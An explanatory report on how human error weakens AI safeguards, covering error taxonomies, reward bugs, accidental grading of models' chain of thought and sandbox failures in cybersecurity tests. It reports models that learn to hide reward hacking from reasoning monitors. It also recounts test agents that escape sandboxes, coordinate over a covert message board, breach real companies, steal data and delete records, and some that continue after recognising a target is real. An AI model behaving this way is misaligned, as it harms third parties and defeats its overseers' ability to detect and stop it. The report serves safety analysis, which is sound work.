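# Human factors in AI safety: how error, bias and deliberate misuse by people weaken AI safeguards

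## What are human factors in AI safety, and which safeguards do they affect?

Human factors is the study of how people's abilities, limits and habits affect the systems they design and run. Most of its evidence comes from aviation, nuclear power and medicine. In AI safety, it covers how people weaken or strengthen the measures that keep AI systems from doing harm. Much AI safety research deals with bad behavior that models learn in training. But people write the training code, choose the tests, read the results and decide when to release a model, and any of them can make a mistake, judge with a bias or deliberately cause harm.

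A *safeguard* is any measure intended to stop an AI system from causing harm. Examples are training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output, testing it before release, monitoring it, limiting who has access to it and requiring a person to approve its actions. A *developer* is an organisation that trains an AI model, including its staff. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a model in a product or in its own work. One company can be both, as when an AI laboratory uses its own model to write its code. An *operator* is a person who runs or supervises an AI system while it works.

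### One model, from design to use

Suppose a developer trains a language model to write software, and a bank later uses the model to maintain its payment system. The first safeguards are written decisions that every later check builds on. Senior staff and researchers decide what the model must refuse to do, how much time to set aside for safety work, and which test results would stop a release.

In training, engineers write the code that rewards the model for good answers. Human raters, often contractors, judge which of two answers is better, and other staff remove dangerous material from the training data. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on all of them.

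Testers then try to provoke harmful behaviour, deciding which behaviour to look for and what counts as a failure. Some read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Managers weigh the results, sometimes presented in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An *independent evaluator*, an outside body that examines a developer's models or practices and reports its own findings, may also take part, but usually has only the access the developer grants.

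At release, engineers switch on the filters, set permissions and write the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before any user's message. Security staff guard the *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters. The bank's engineers also decide which databases the model can reach and which of its actions need a person's approval.

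Once the model is in use, an operator at the bank reads the changes it proposes and approves or rejects them. Staff at the developer investigate alerts from monitoring software. Users can report odd behaviour, paste secrets into the wrong window or look for ways round a restriction. Software, including other AI models, now does some of the rating, testing and monitoring, but people still have to choose that software, set its thresholds and decide how to respond to its alerts.

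### Slips, mistakes and violations

People fail at these jobs in different ways, and what helps depends on the kind of failure. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason sorted errors by intention. In a *slip*, a person's actions do not go as planned, as when a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5. The error is called a *lapse* if memory failed. In a *mistake*, the actions go as planned but the plan is wrong, as when a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney disease.

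Slips happen when skilled people do familiar work without thinking, often after something has changed just enough to make the habit wrong. Reason gives the example of a Welsh bus driver who in 1982 drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, killing six people, on a route where he normally drove a single-decker. Mistakes tend to happen when people have less experience of the situation. Some come from misapplying a rule that usually works. Others come from situations so new that no rule exists, where Reason considers errors certain. Developers who test a new kind of model probably spend much of their time in such situations.

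A *violation* is the act of knowingly breaking a rule. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes most violations as well-meaning attempts to get the job done, often by cutting corners when the task or equipment is badly designed. It regards sabotage as rare, but that judgement is about ordinary workplaces, few of which hold anything as tempting to steal as the weights of a leading AI model.

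The remedies also differ. According to HSE, training cannot eliminate slips, but better design can make them less likely. Training in good procedures is the main defence against mistakes. Violations call for workable rules, an explanation of why the rules exist, and a better chance of noticing when people break them. So a security course will do little to stop a tired engineer from ticking the wrong box on a permissions page, but a default that keeps files private may do more. HSE also warns that a failure may not fit neatly into one category.

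### Active failures, latent conditions and layers with holes

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasted two ways of explaining an accident. Investigators who take the "person approach" look for whoever made the error and blame forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness. Those who take the "system approach" assume that people will err even in the best organisations, and ask why the defences failed to contain the error.

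Reason's own model belongs to the second approach. An *active failure* is an unsafe act (a slip, lapse, mistake or violation) by someone in direct contact with the system. Its effect is immediate and usually short-lived. A *latent condition* is a weakness that designers, managers or the people who write procedures left in the system through earlier decisions, which were sometimes reasonable at the time. It does no harm until something else triggers it. Reason pictured the defences of a hazardous technology as slices of Swiss cheese in a row, with holes that open, close and move. An accident can happen only when the holes in many slices momentarily line up.

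Suppose an engineer at the bank gives the model access to live customer records because setting up a copy would take a week. Months later, a manager halves the team that reviews the model's changes. Neither decision causes harm until a tired operator approves a command that deletes the records. The approval is the active failure, but an inquiry that stopped there would leave the live access and the smaller review team in place for the next operator.

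Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, drew on a nuclear industry analysis of 180 event reports from 1983 and 1984, which identified 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of these causes and design deficiencies 33%. But operators initiated only about 8% of all the causes, and most of the rest began in maintenance or in decisions by managers. Among the human performance problems, 43% were deficient procedures or documentation, and 16% were failures to follow procedures.

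Two of Reason's observations from that paper apply to AI with little change. First, managers dividing a budget tend to favour production over safety, because spending on production brings quick and clear results, while spending on safety mostly brings no visible result. Second, automatic defences make a system harder for its operators to understand and leave them with little to do except watch. An operator who supervises a coding model is in much the same position.

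The 8% figure describes nuclear plants four decades ago, and it is unknown whether it would hold for AI companies. Reason compared latent weaknesses to germs already in the body, and he acknowledged that this idea was "far from being a workable theory". He wrote that it would be of little use if investigators could recognise such weaknesses only after an accident. The model indicates where to look but doesn't give the probability that a particular set of holes will line up.

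### What a second layer is worth

How much a second safeguard helps depends heavily on whether it fails independently of the first. For example, suppose an automated test misses 10% of faults and a human reviewer also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same fault in 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 1%.

Now suppose that 30% of each check's failures share a cause. Perhaps the same engineer wrote the test and briefed the reviewer, and overlooked the same danger both times. That shared cause defeats both checks in 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%, of cases. Each check also fails separately in 7% of cases, and those failures coincide in 0.07², or about 0.5%, of cases. Together the checks miss about 3.5% of faults, compared with 1% if all their failures were independent.

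With that much overlap, a third check of the same quality hardly helps if the common cause defeats it too:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two checks miss | Three checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the overlap for a real AI developer's safeguards. Still, the example shows that the best remedy depends on the size of the overlap. With a 30% overlap, removing the common cause would cut the two checks' joint misses from 3.5% to about 0.5%, while adding a third check would cut them only to 3.0%. With a 5% overlap, adding a third check would work better, cutting joint misses to about 0.6%, compared with about 0.9% for removing the common cause.

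People create weaknesses that several safeguards share, and they do so in several ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias passes whatever the automated test has passed, so the review largely repeats the test. *Normalisation of deviance* happens when people come to see breaking a rule as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. It can weaken several checks at once, because colleagues learn from one another which steps they can skip.

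An *insider* is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems or information, and a *malicious insider* deliberately uses that access to steal, sabotage or secretly alter them. The arithmetic fails altogether against a malicious insider because it assumes that faults occur in the layers at random, whereas someone who knows where the holes are can target them.

### The objection to "human error"

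Many safety researchers distrust the phrase "human error". People apply it after something has gone wrong, when they know which warning mattered and which choice led to harm, but the person at the controls didn't know either at the time. In experiments, people judge the conduct in a story more harshly when they learn that it ended badly than when they learn that it ended well, even if they are warned that knowing the outcome may sway them. *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, reports that investigators typically attribute over 70% of critical incidents in large complex systems to human error, and argues that the regularity of this finding has built confidence in a "human error problem". The researchers who distrust the phrase think a finding of human error should be the start of an investigation, because if the investigation ends there, problems such as a confusing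 screen or an impossible schedule don't get fixed.

The term "use error" grew out of this complaint. In 1995 William Hyman argued in a trade magazine for medical device makers that the term "user error" misplaced the blame, and that manufacturers should attend to their products' usability. John Bethune, who edited the magazine at the time, wrote two decades later that people still blamed users for bad design.

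FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) uses the new term. It defines a use error as something a user did, or failed to do, that differed from what the manufacturer expected and led to a result the user did not expect. The result must also have caused harm or been capable of causing it, and must not have come solely from a device failure. The definition does not mention carelessness. A separate term, "abnormal use", covers intentional acts, such as reckless use and sabotage, that no reasonable design of the controls could prevent. These definitions are from the 2016 edition, which FDA (2026) replaced in August.

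Some critics, including the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, would go further and drop the notion of error entirely. Hollnagel argues that people constantly adjust how they work, and that the same adjustments that sometimes lead to failure usually make things go right.

That goes too far for AI safeguards, where it matters a great deal whether an engineer disabled a monitor by accident, to save time or to hide a theft. Reason himself wanted organisations to agree on a line between blameless and blameworthy acts, because staff who expect punishment for every lapse stop reporting them. But he thought most unsafe acts were blameless, and cited a judgement that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were.

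Here, "error" means a slip, a lapse or a mistake, not a violation. The term describes an event that needs explaining and does not imply blame. A bad design can itself result from someone's error, made earlier and further from the accident.

### Counting human and AI causes

The AI Risk Repository, a database maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has the figures closest to a measure of how much of the danger from AI comes from people. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered risks from published lists and classifications. Their March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and they could sort 1,480 of these by cause. They attributed 42% to the decisions or actions of AI systems and 38% to those of humans. The other 21% arose from the interaction of the two or had no clear source (the figures are rounded). Intentional and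 unintentional causes accounted for 35% each. 13% of the risks arose before deployment and 62% after it.

Each entry records only that somebody thought a risk worth listing, so these figures don't measure how often anything happens. A document that divides fraud into five kinds contributes five entries, and a catastrophe that has never occurred counts as much as a scam that occurs daily. Slattery and colleagues say that they could not capture likelihood or severity. They also acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI is a simplification, and that many "AI risks" require human action during design or development. In Reason's terms, the label "AI" may identify only the last step in a chain that began with somebody's decision.

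By contrast, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, attributes 699 actual incidents mainly to AI, 281 to humans and 8 to neither, a human share of 28%. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes a larger set of 1,600 reports drawn from the same database and classified by a language model. It reports that about half of those incidents were intentional, that 2% arose before deployment, and that the human share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

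Much of that human share is probably outsiders using AI to deceive people, since the most common purpose of the systems in the reports was making deepfake videos. Members of the public and subject experts submit the reports voluntarily, and they have a good chance of seeing a celebrity deepfake but almost no chance of learning that an engineer at an AI developer left a filter off for an afternoon.

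## How do mistakes during training weaken a model's safeguards?

Developers teach a model much of its good behaviour through *reinforcement learning*, in which software scores what the model does and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the scoring is wrong, the model learns the wrong thing. A coding error at OpenAI in 2019 taught a model the reverse of what its trainers wanted. More recent errors at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are harder to see, because they affect the written reasoning that developers read to check whether a model is misbehaving.

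### How a reward shapes a model

In one round of reinforcement learning, called an episode, the model receives a task and writes an answer or takes a series of actions. A grader then scores the result with a number, the *reward*. The grader may be a short program that runs tests, or another model that imitates human judgement. The training code then changes the model's weights slightly, making whatever earned a high reward more likely and whatever earned a low one less likely. This process repeats, often millions of times.

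The engineers' intentions affect this training loop only through the reward. A bug in the reward can push the model towards a different goal while training runs as smoothly as before, whereas an ordinary bug often crashes a program or produces obvious nonsense.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes such a bug. The researchers wanted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from novels in a "positive and happy" way. People picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers trained a *reward model* to predict those choices. The reward model gives each continuation a score, r, and the predicted chance that people will pick it is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first continuation a 61% chance.

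Training for a high score alone ruins the text. In a trial that used an automatic measure of cheerfulness and no restraint, the model produced strings like "easily easily easily". So the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to a continuation, ρ is the probability the original model assigned to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Gibberish incurs a large penalty because its probability under the original model is very low.

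### The reversed sign

While reorganising their code, the OpenAI team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce gibberish, since reversing the whole of R turns the penalty for unnatural text into a bonus. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two reversals of the penalty apparently cancelled out, which left only the score reversed. Some invented numbers show the effect:

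| Continuation | Score | Penalty | Intended reward | Whole reward reversed | Penalty reversed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 0.5 | **1.5** | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Explicit and fluent | −3 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | **2.5** |
| Gibberish | 0 | 6 | −6 | **6** | −6 |

When both signs are flipped, the training favours text that is fluent but of the kind people liked least.

The raters' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and not to choose it, even if it was cheerful. The bug reversed this safeguard, and the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output". A reward model that had learned more accurately what to avoid could let the faulty code steer towards it more precisely.

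The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished, so nobody stopped it. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run that was going wrong, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker on an assembly line halt production. In some of the team's experiments, people rated the model's latest output while training continued, so a rater could have seen the trouble hours before a researcher woke up. Without a way to stop the run, a rater could only give the text a low rating, which under the reversed reward would have encouraged more of it.

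The same team had another failure when it trained models to summarise news articles. The main model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, yet raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles. The copying was harder to recognise as a failure than the explicit text because the high ratings made it look like success. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy, and admitted that they had failed to detect this. In Reason's terms, the reversed sign was a slip, while the summarising failure was closer to a mistake, since the code did what the team intended but rewarded the wrong thing.

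### Why developers try not to grade the reasoning

Like the copying, the recent errors occur while training appears to go well. They concern the chain of thought, which developers read mainly to catch *reward hacking*, where a model earns the reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For instance, a coding model might alter a test so that it passes instead of fixing the faulty program.

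OpenAI has found that advanced reasoning models often state such plans openly, in phrases like "Let's hack", and that a second language model can effectively flag the misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A model may pass a test either by repairing the program or by altering the test, and the difference may be clear only in its reasoning.

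Suppose the grader sees the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and marks the model down whenever it writes that it will cheat. Training can then raise the reward either by making the model cheat less or by making it mention cheating less. OpenAI warns that under strong direct supervision of their reasoning, models can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* turns this into a general rule that developers should never train a model on the signal they use to catch its misbehaviour.

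Breaking the rule can cause several safeguards to fail for the same reason, because testers, monitoring software and incident investigators all rely on the same chain of thought.

### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic accidentally broke the rule more than once. Redwood Research, a non-profit that researches AI safety, compiled the company's disclosures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought).

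The largest error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. It went unnoticed long enough to also affect Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate technical error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic found that error sooner and reported it in the documentation for Opus 4.6. An older model, Claude Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

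Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic for repeating the mistake. It argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the small error so that nothing similar could happen again, but the larger error still reached Mythos. Redwood speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, exposing the reasoning was a slip, and the lack of anyone responsible for checking was a latent condition.

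Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in the 4.6 models should have taken a few person-hours, and setting up a fairly reliable check a couple of person-weeks. Arithmetic supports the first figure. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 will miss all of them with probability 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%, provided the person reading the sample knows what to look for. The same sample would miss the smaller error about 99% of the time. Redwood acknowledges that the smaller error was harder to spot, but thinks it could still have affected the model's behaviour because it came so late in training.

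How much harm the 8% did is less clear. Anthropic traced the error to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. If the grader only checked whether a spreadsheet was correct, the reasoning would not have affected the reward, so exposing it would have taught the model nothing. But a language model grader may use broader criteria, and it may well lower the score if it reads a plan to cheat, even without being told to.

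Redwood doesn't regard the accidents as the main reason to distrust Claude's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to ordinary training on outputs, which can also affect the reasoning because the models don't sharply separate the two.

Redwood also concedes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority, and it does not take the incidents as representative of the company's safety work. But the incidents do show that Anthropic had no dependable way to check that the chain of thought was protected, even after an error had shown that it needed one. Redwood worries more about later models, because AI systems will do more of the development work and people will have less time to check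 it.

### Google's measurement of the effect

Google has published figures on the effects of one such error. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's main results.

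During the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the terms would therefore have given the false impression that the model was behaving better. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This comparison is the best evidence that the penalty, and not some other effect of long training, made the model mention hacks less often.

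If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number that left no trace in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The other 80 or so still left some trace. A monitor would therefore have kept much of its value but missed about a third of the hacks, and nothing in their reasoning would have revealed the misses. Two small runs can't establish how large the effect would be in a leading model.

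Cheng also pointed out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which could make it easier for the model to hide a plan. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures this ability did not yet exist. There is no evidence that a training error caused it.

### OpenAI's discovery in its own past runs

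In its post about Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects when a grader can see the reasoning, ran it on past training runs, and found the same problem in several of its released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of these models, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the *trajectories*, the records of what the model wrote and did in each episode.

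*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* is Redwood Research's assessment of findings that OpenAI shared with it in an early draft ("RL" is reinforcement learning). OpenAI had two main reasons to think the damage was small. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave, and the models' *monitorability*, a measure of how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

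Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. It still worried about a possible rare but important effect. If GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only in those cases, that would be 15 trajectories in a million, too few to shift the average scores. Yet the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish, and OpenAI would lose evidence that the model was badly misaligned. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

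The size of the whole training run determines whether so few trajectories could teach a model anything, but OpenAI keeps that size secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. Nearly all of them used more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change much. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but thought rare admissions of bad intentions might disappear more easily.

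Google's result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. In Google's run, the penalty for shortcuts applied directly to the reasoning, whereas OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning but seem to have made little use of it. How strongly the reasoning affects the reward probably matters more than the percentage of episodes in which a grader could read it.

### Finding the errors and undoing them

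The four main cases differ in how they came to light and in what a developer could do afterwards:

| Case | How it came to light | How far it went | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reversed sign, 2019 | Researchers saw the result when they woke | One training run | Yes, by fixing the code and starting again |
| Anthropic's 8% exposure | Anthropic found it after a long delay | Three models | Only by retraining those models |
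| Google's penalty on reasoning | Google analysed an existing run | One small run, as far as the published figures go | Yes, by discarding the run |
| OpenAI's exposed reasoning | An automatic scan of past runs | Several released models | Only by retraining those models |

Fixing the code protects the next run, but it doesn't correct a model that has already learned from the error, and it may not fully protect later models. Developers sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, and Redwood points out that a new model could pick up uninformative habits of reasoning that way. Later training can also remove visible oddities without removing their cause, so a fault may be harder to find in a finished model than in a half-trained one.

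### Does disclosure make careful companies look worse?

A developer that discloses a training error can look worse than one that hasn't, at least for a while. When Redwood criticised Anthropic and praised OpenAI, both companies had exposed their models' reasoning to graders, but only Anthropic had said so. OpenAI looked better because it had not yet scanned for the error. A developer that reports no such errors may have made none, kept quiet about them, or never looked, so counting admitted errors favours the developers that search least.

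Redwood thanked both companies for their openness, without which there would have been little to criticise, but openness doesn't excuse everything. It is fairer to judge a developer by how long an error lasted, and whether the same kind of error recurred after the developer knew about it, than by how many errors it admitted. Anthropic can be criticised on both counts. OpenAI deserves credit for its scan, although it ran the scan after releasing the affected models.

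The reassuring parts of a disclosure need more scrutiny than the embarrassing parts, because a company has little reason to invent a mistake and good reason to play down its effects. Redwood found OpenAI's conclusions reasonable if it trusted the company to report fairly, but "absolutely not convincing" if it assumed the company had picked its evidence to persuade. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. Redwood's staff would like to do more of these reviews, so they have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

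A shared test would make companies easier to compare than voluntary disclosures do. OpenAI has published monitorability results in the documentation for several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and has released code and some of the data so that other developers can report the same measure. Some of the tests use private data, so outsiders can't rerun them. A model could also keep a steady score even if it had stopped mentioning the one thing its developer most needed to know, as Redwood's example of the 15 trajectories in a million illustrates.

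## How do configuration mistakes let AI systems or secrets out?

Developers test how well a model can hack by giving it targets inside a *sandbox*, a set of isolated computers where it can run programs without affecting anything outside. During such tests in the first seven months of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations. In most of these cases somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake.

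### What a sandbox isolates

In a common kind of test called *capture the flag*, the model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network to find a hidden piece of text. The sandbox should cut the model off from the public internet, the developer's own systems and, often, other copies of the model working on other tasks.

Engineers isolate a test sandbox through settings that control which addresses it can reach, which shared services it can use and which passwords it contains. A wrong setting may go unnoticed because the test still runs and produces a score.

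The settings matter more than usual in these tests because developers switch off other safeguards. To measure the most a model can do, they run it without the filters that block hacking in released products. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Some testers object to a ban on internet access for all sandboxes, though such a rule would be simple to check. Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for several leading developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some tests are unrealistic without the internet because real attackers use it. Staff therefore have to know, for each test, whether the connection should be open.

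### Anthropic's four incidents

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that Irregular built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. If so, this was a mistake rather than a slip, since people on both sides were following a plan based on a false belief about the other.

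In January 2026, in the earliest incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional target. Irregular had invented the target for an exercise. It normally checks that such names are not already in use, but it missed a little-known website with the same name. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and broke in. It took passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later said that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.

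Claude Mythos 5 published a package with hidden malicious code on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most of their Python software. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In the remaining incident, an internal research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the company was real.

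Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an intrusion by its own models, and found three of them the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected anything. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, so Anthropic found the January incident only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

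The incidents were easy to miss because they were rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six bad ones, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At one in 10,000, a reviewer reading 1,000 random transcripts would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its transcripts. The incidents are also hard to detect with automatic alarms, because hacking tests are full of the behaviour that security software looks for.

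Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built software that monitors for a model probing the limits of its sandbox or unexpectedly getting online. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its testing partners to check the isolation before every test and confirm that each task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way out of the sandbox.

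Another change is that testers should now write "You should not access the internet" in the model's instructions instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the old wording becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that a real website is fake. The new wording still forbids access in that case.

### The same fault at Meta and Google

Irregular traced its other customers' later disclosures to the same underlying issue. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a CNN report quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The model also made changes to the company's internal systems, according to a report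 in The Information summarised in Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Once again, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the internet connection was open by accident. Sabin reports that Gemini used basic methods and stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that it took no information. Google contacted those affected and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Irregular says it told all the relevant developers in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm the incidents until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

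Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also lists OpenAI among the developers whose models got out during Irregular's tests, bringing the total to four competitors that used the same supplier. That shared tester was a common cause of failure, although an outside tester looks like an extra layer of protection for each developer.

A typical job at Irregular involves thousands of simulations and takes 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to recheck old settings. The company now plans to recheck its invented names before each run, since anybody can register a matching domain after the first check. It also plans to write down each test's set-up and assumptions with the customer and is expanding manual review of what models do.

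### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In OpenAI's most serious incident, by contrast, the company had blocked the models' direct access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in July of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The models ran as *agents*, meaning they used software tools and acted without a person directing each step. OpenAI let them install software through an internal service called Artifactory, which could go online.

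The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the answers to their test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The flaw was in another company's product, but OpenAI's own decisions made things worse. It had given many sandboxes the same Artifactory password, which let agents that should have worked alone leave messages for one another. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had also not applied its chain-of-thought monitors to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before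 Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports an error in training, which had rewarded some agents for getting round broken tools in ways that nobody intended.

Staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and others reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
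- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Engineers closed the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents rebuilt the message board and got back online.

OpenAI says the people leading the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier. The 27 June decision looks worse now than it probably did then, because an alert about hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test.

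Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried that OpenAI's data might be affected. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and they linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

OpenAI then shut down the research model, locked away its weights and paused some training. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be enough under the new rule.

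OpenAI also let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Three researchers worked at the company's offices over a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Was it the setting or the model?

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the model's behaviour was not the main problem. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for it to treat real systems as simulated. By September, Anthropic had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, since they rested only on what Claude wrote. It also faulted the models for biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real and for a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

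The best evidence concerns Mythos 5, which could recognise the real internet, though something about being in the middle of the task made it far less likely to do so. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

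Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious upload, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. A false belief that the internet wasn't real therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. Anthropic cautions that the reruns started from a record that already contained bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it.

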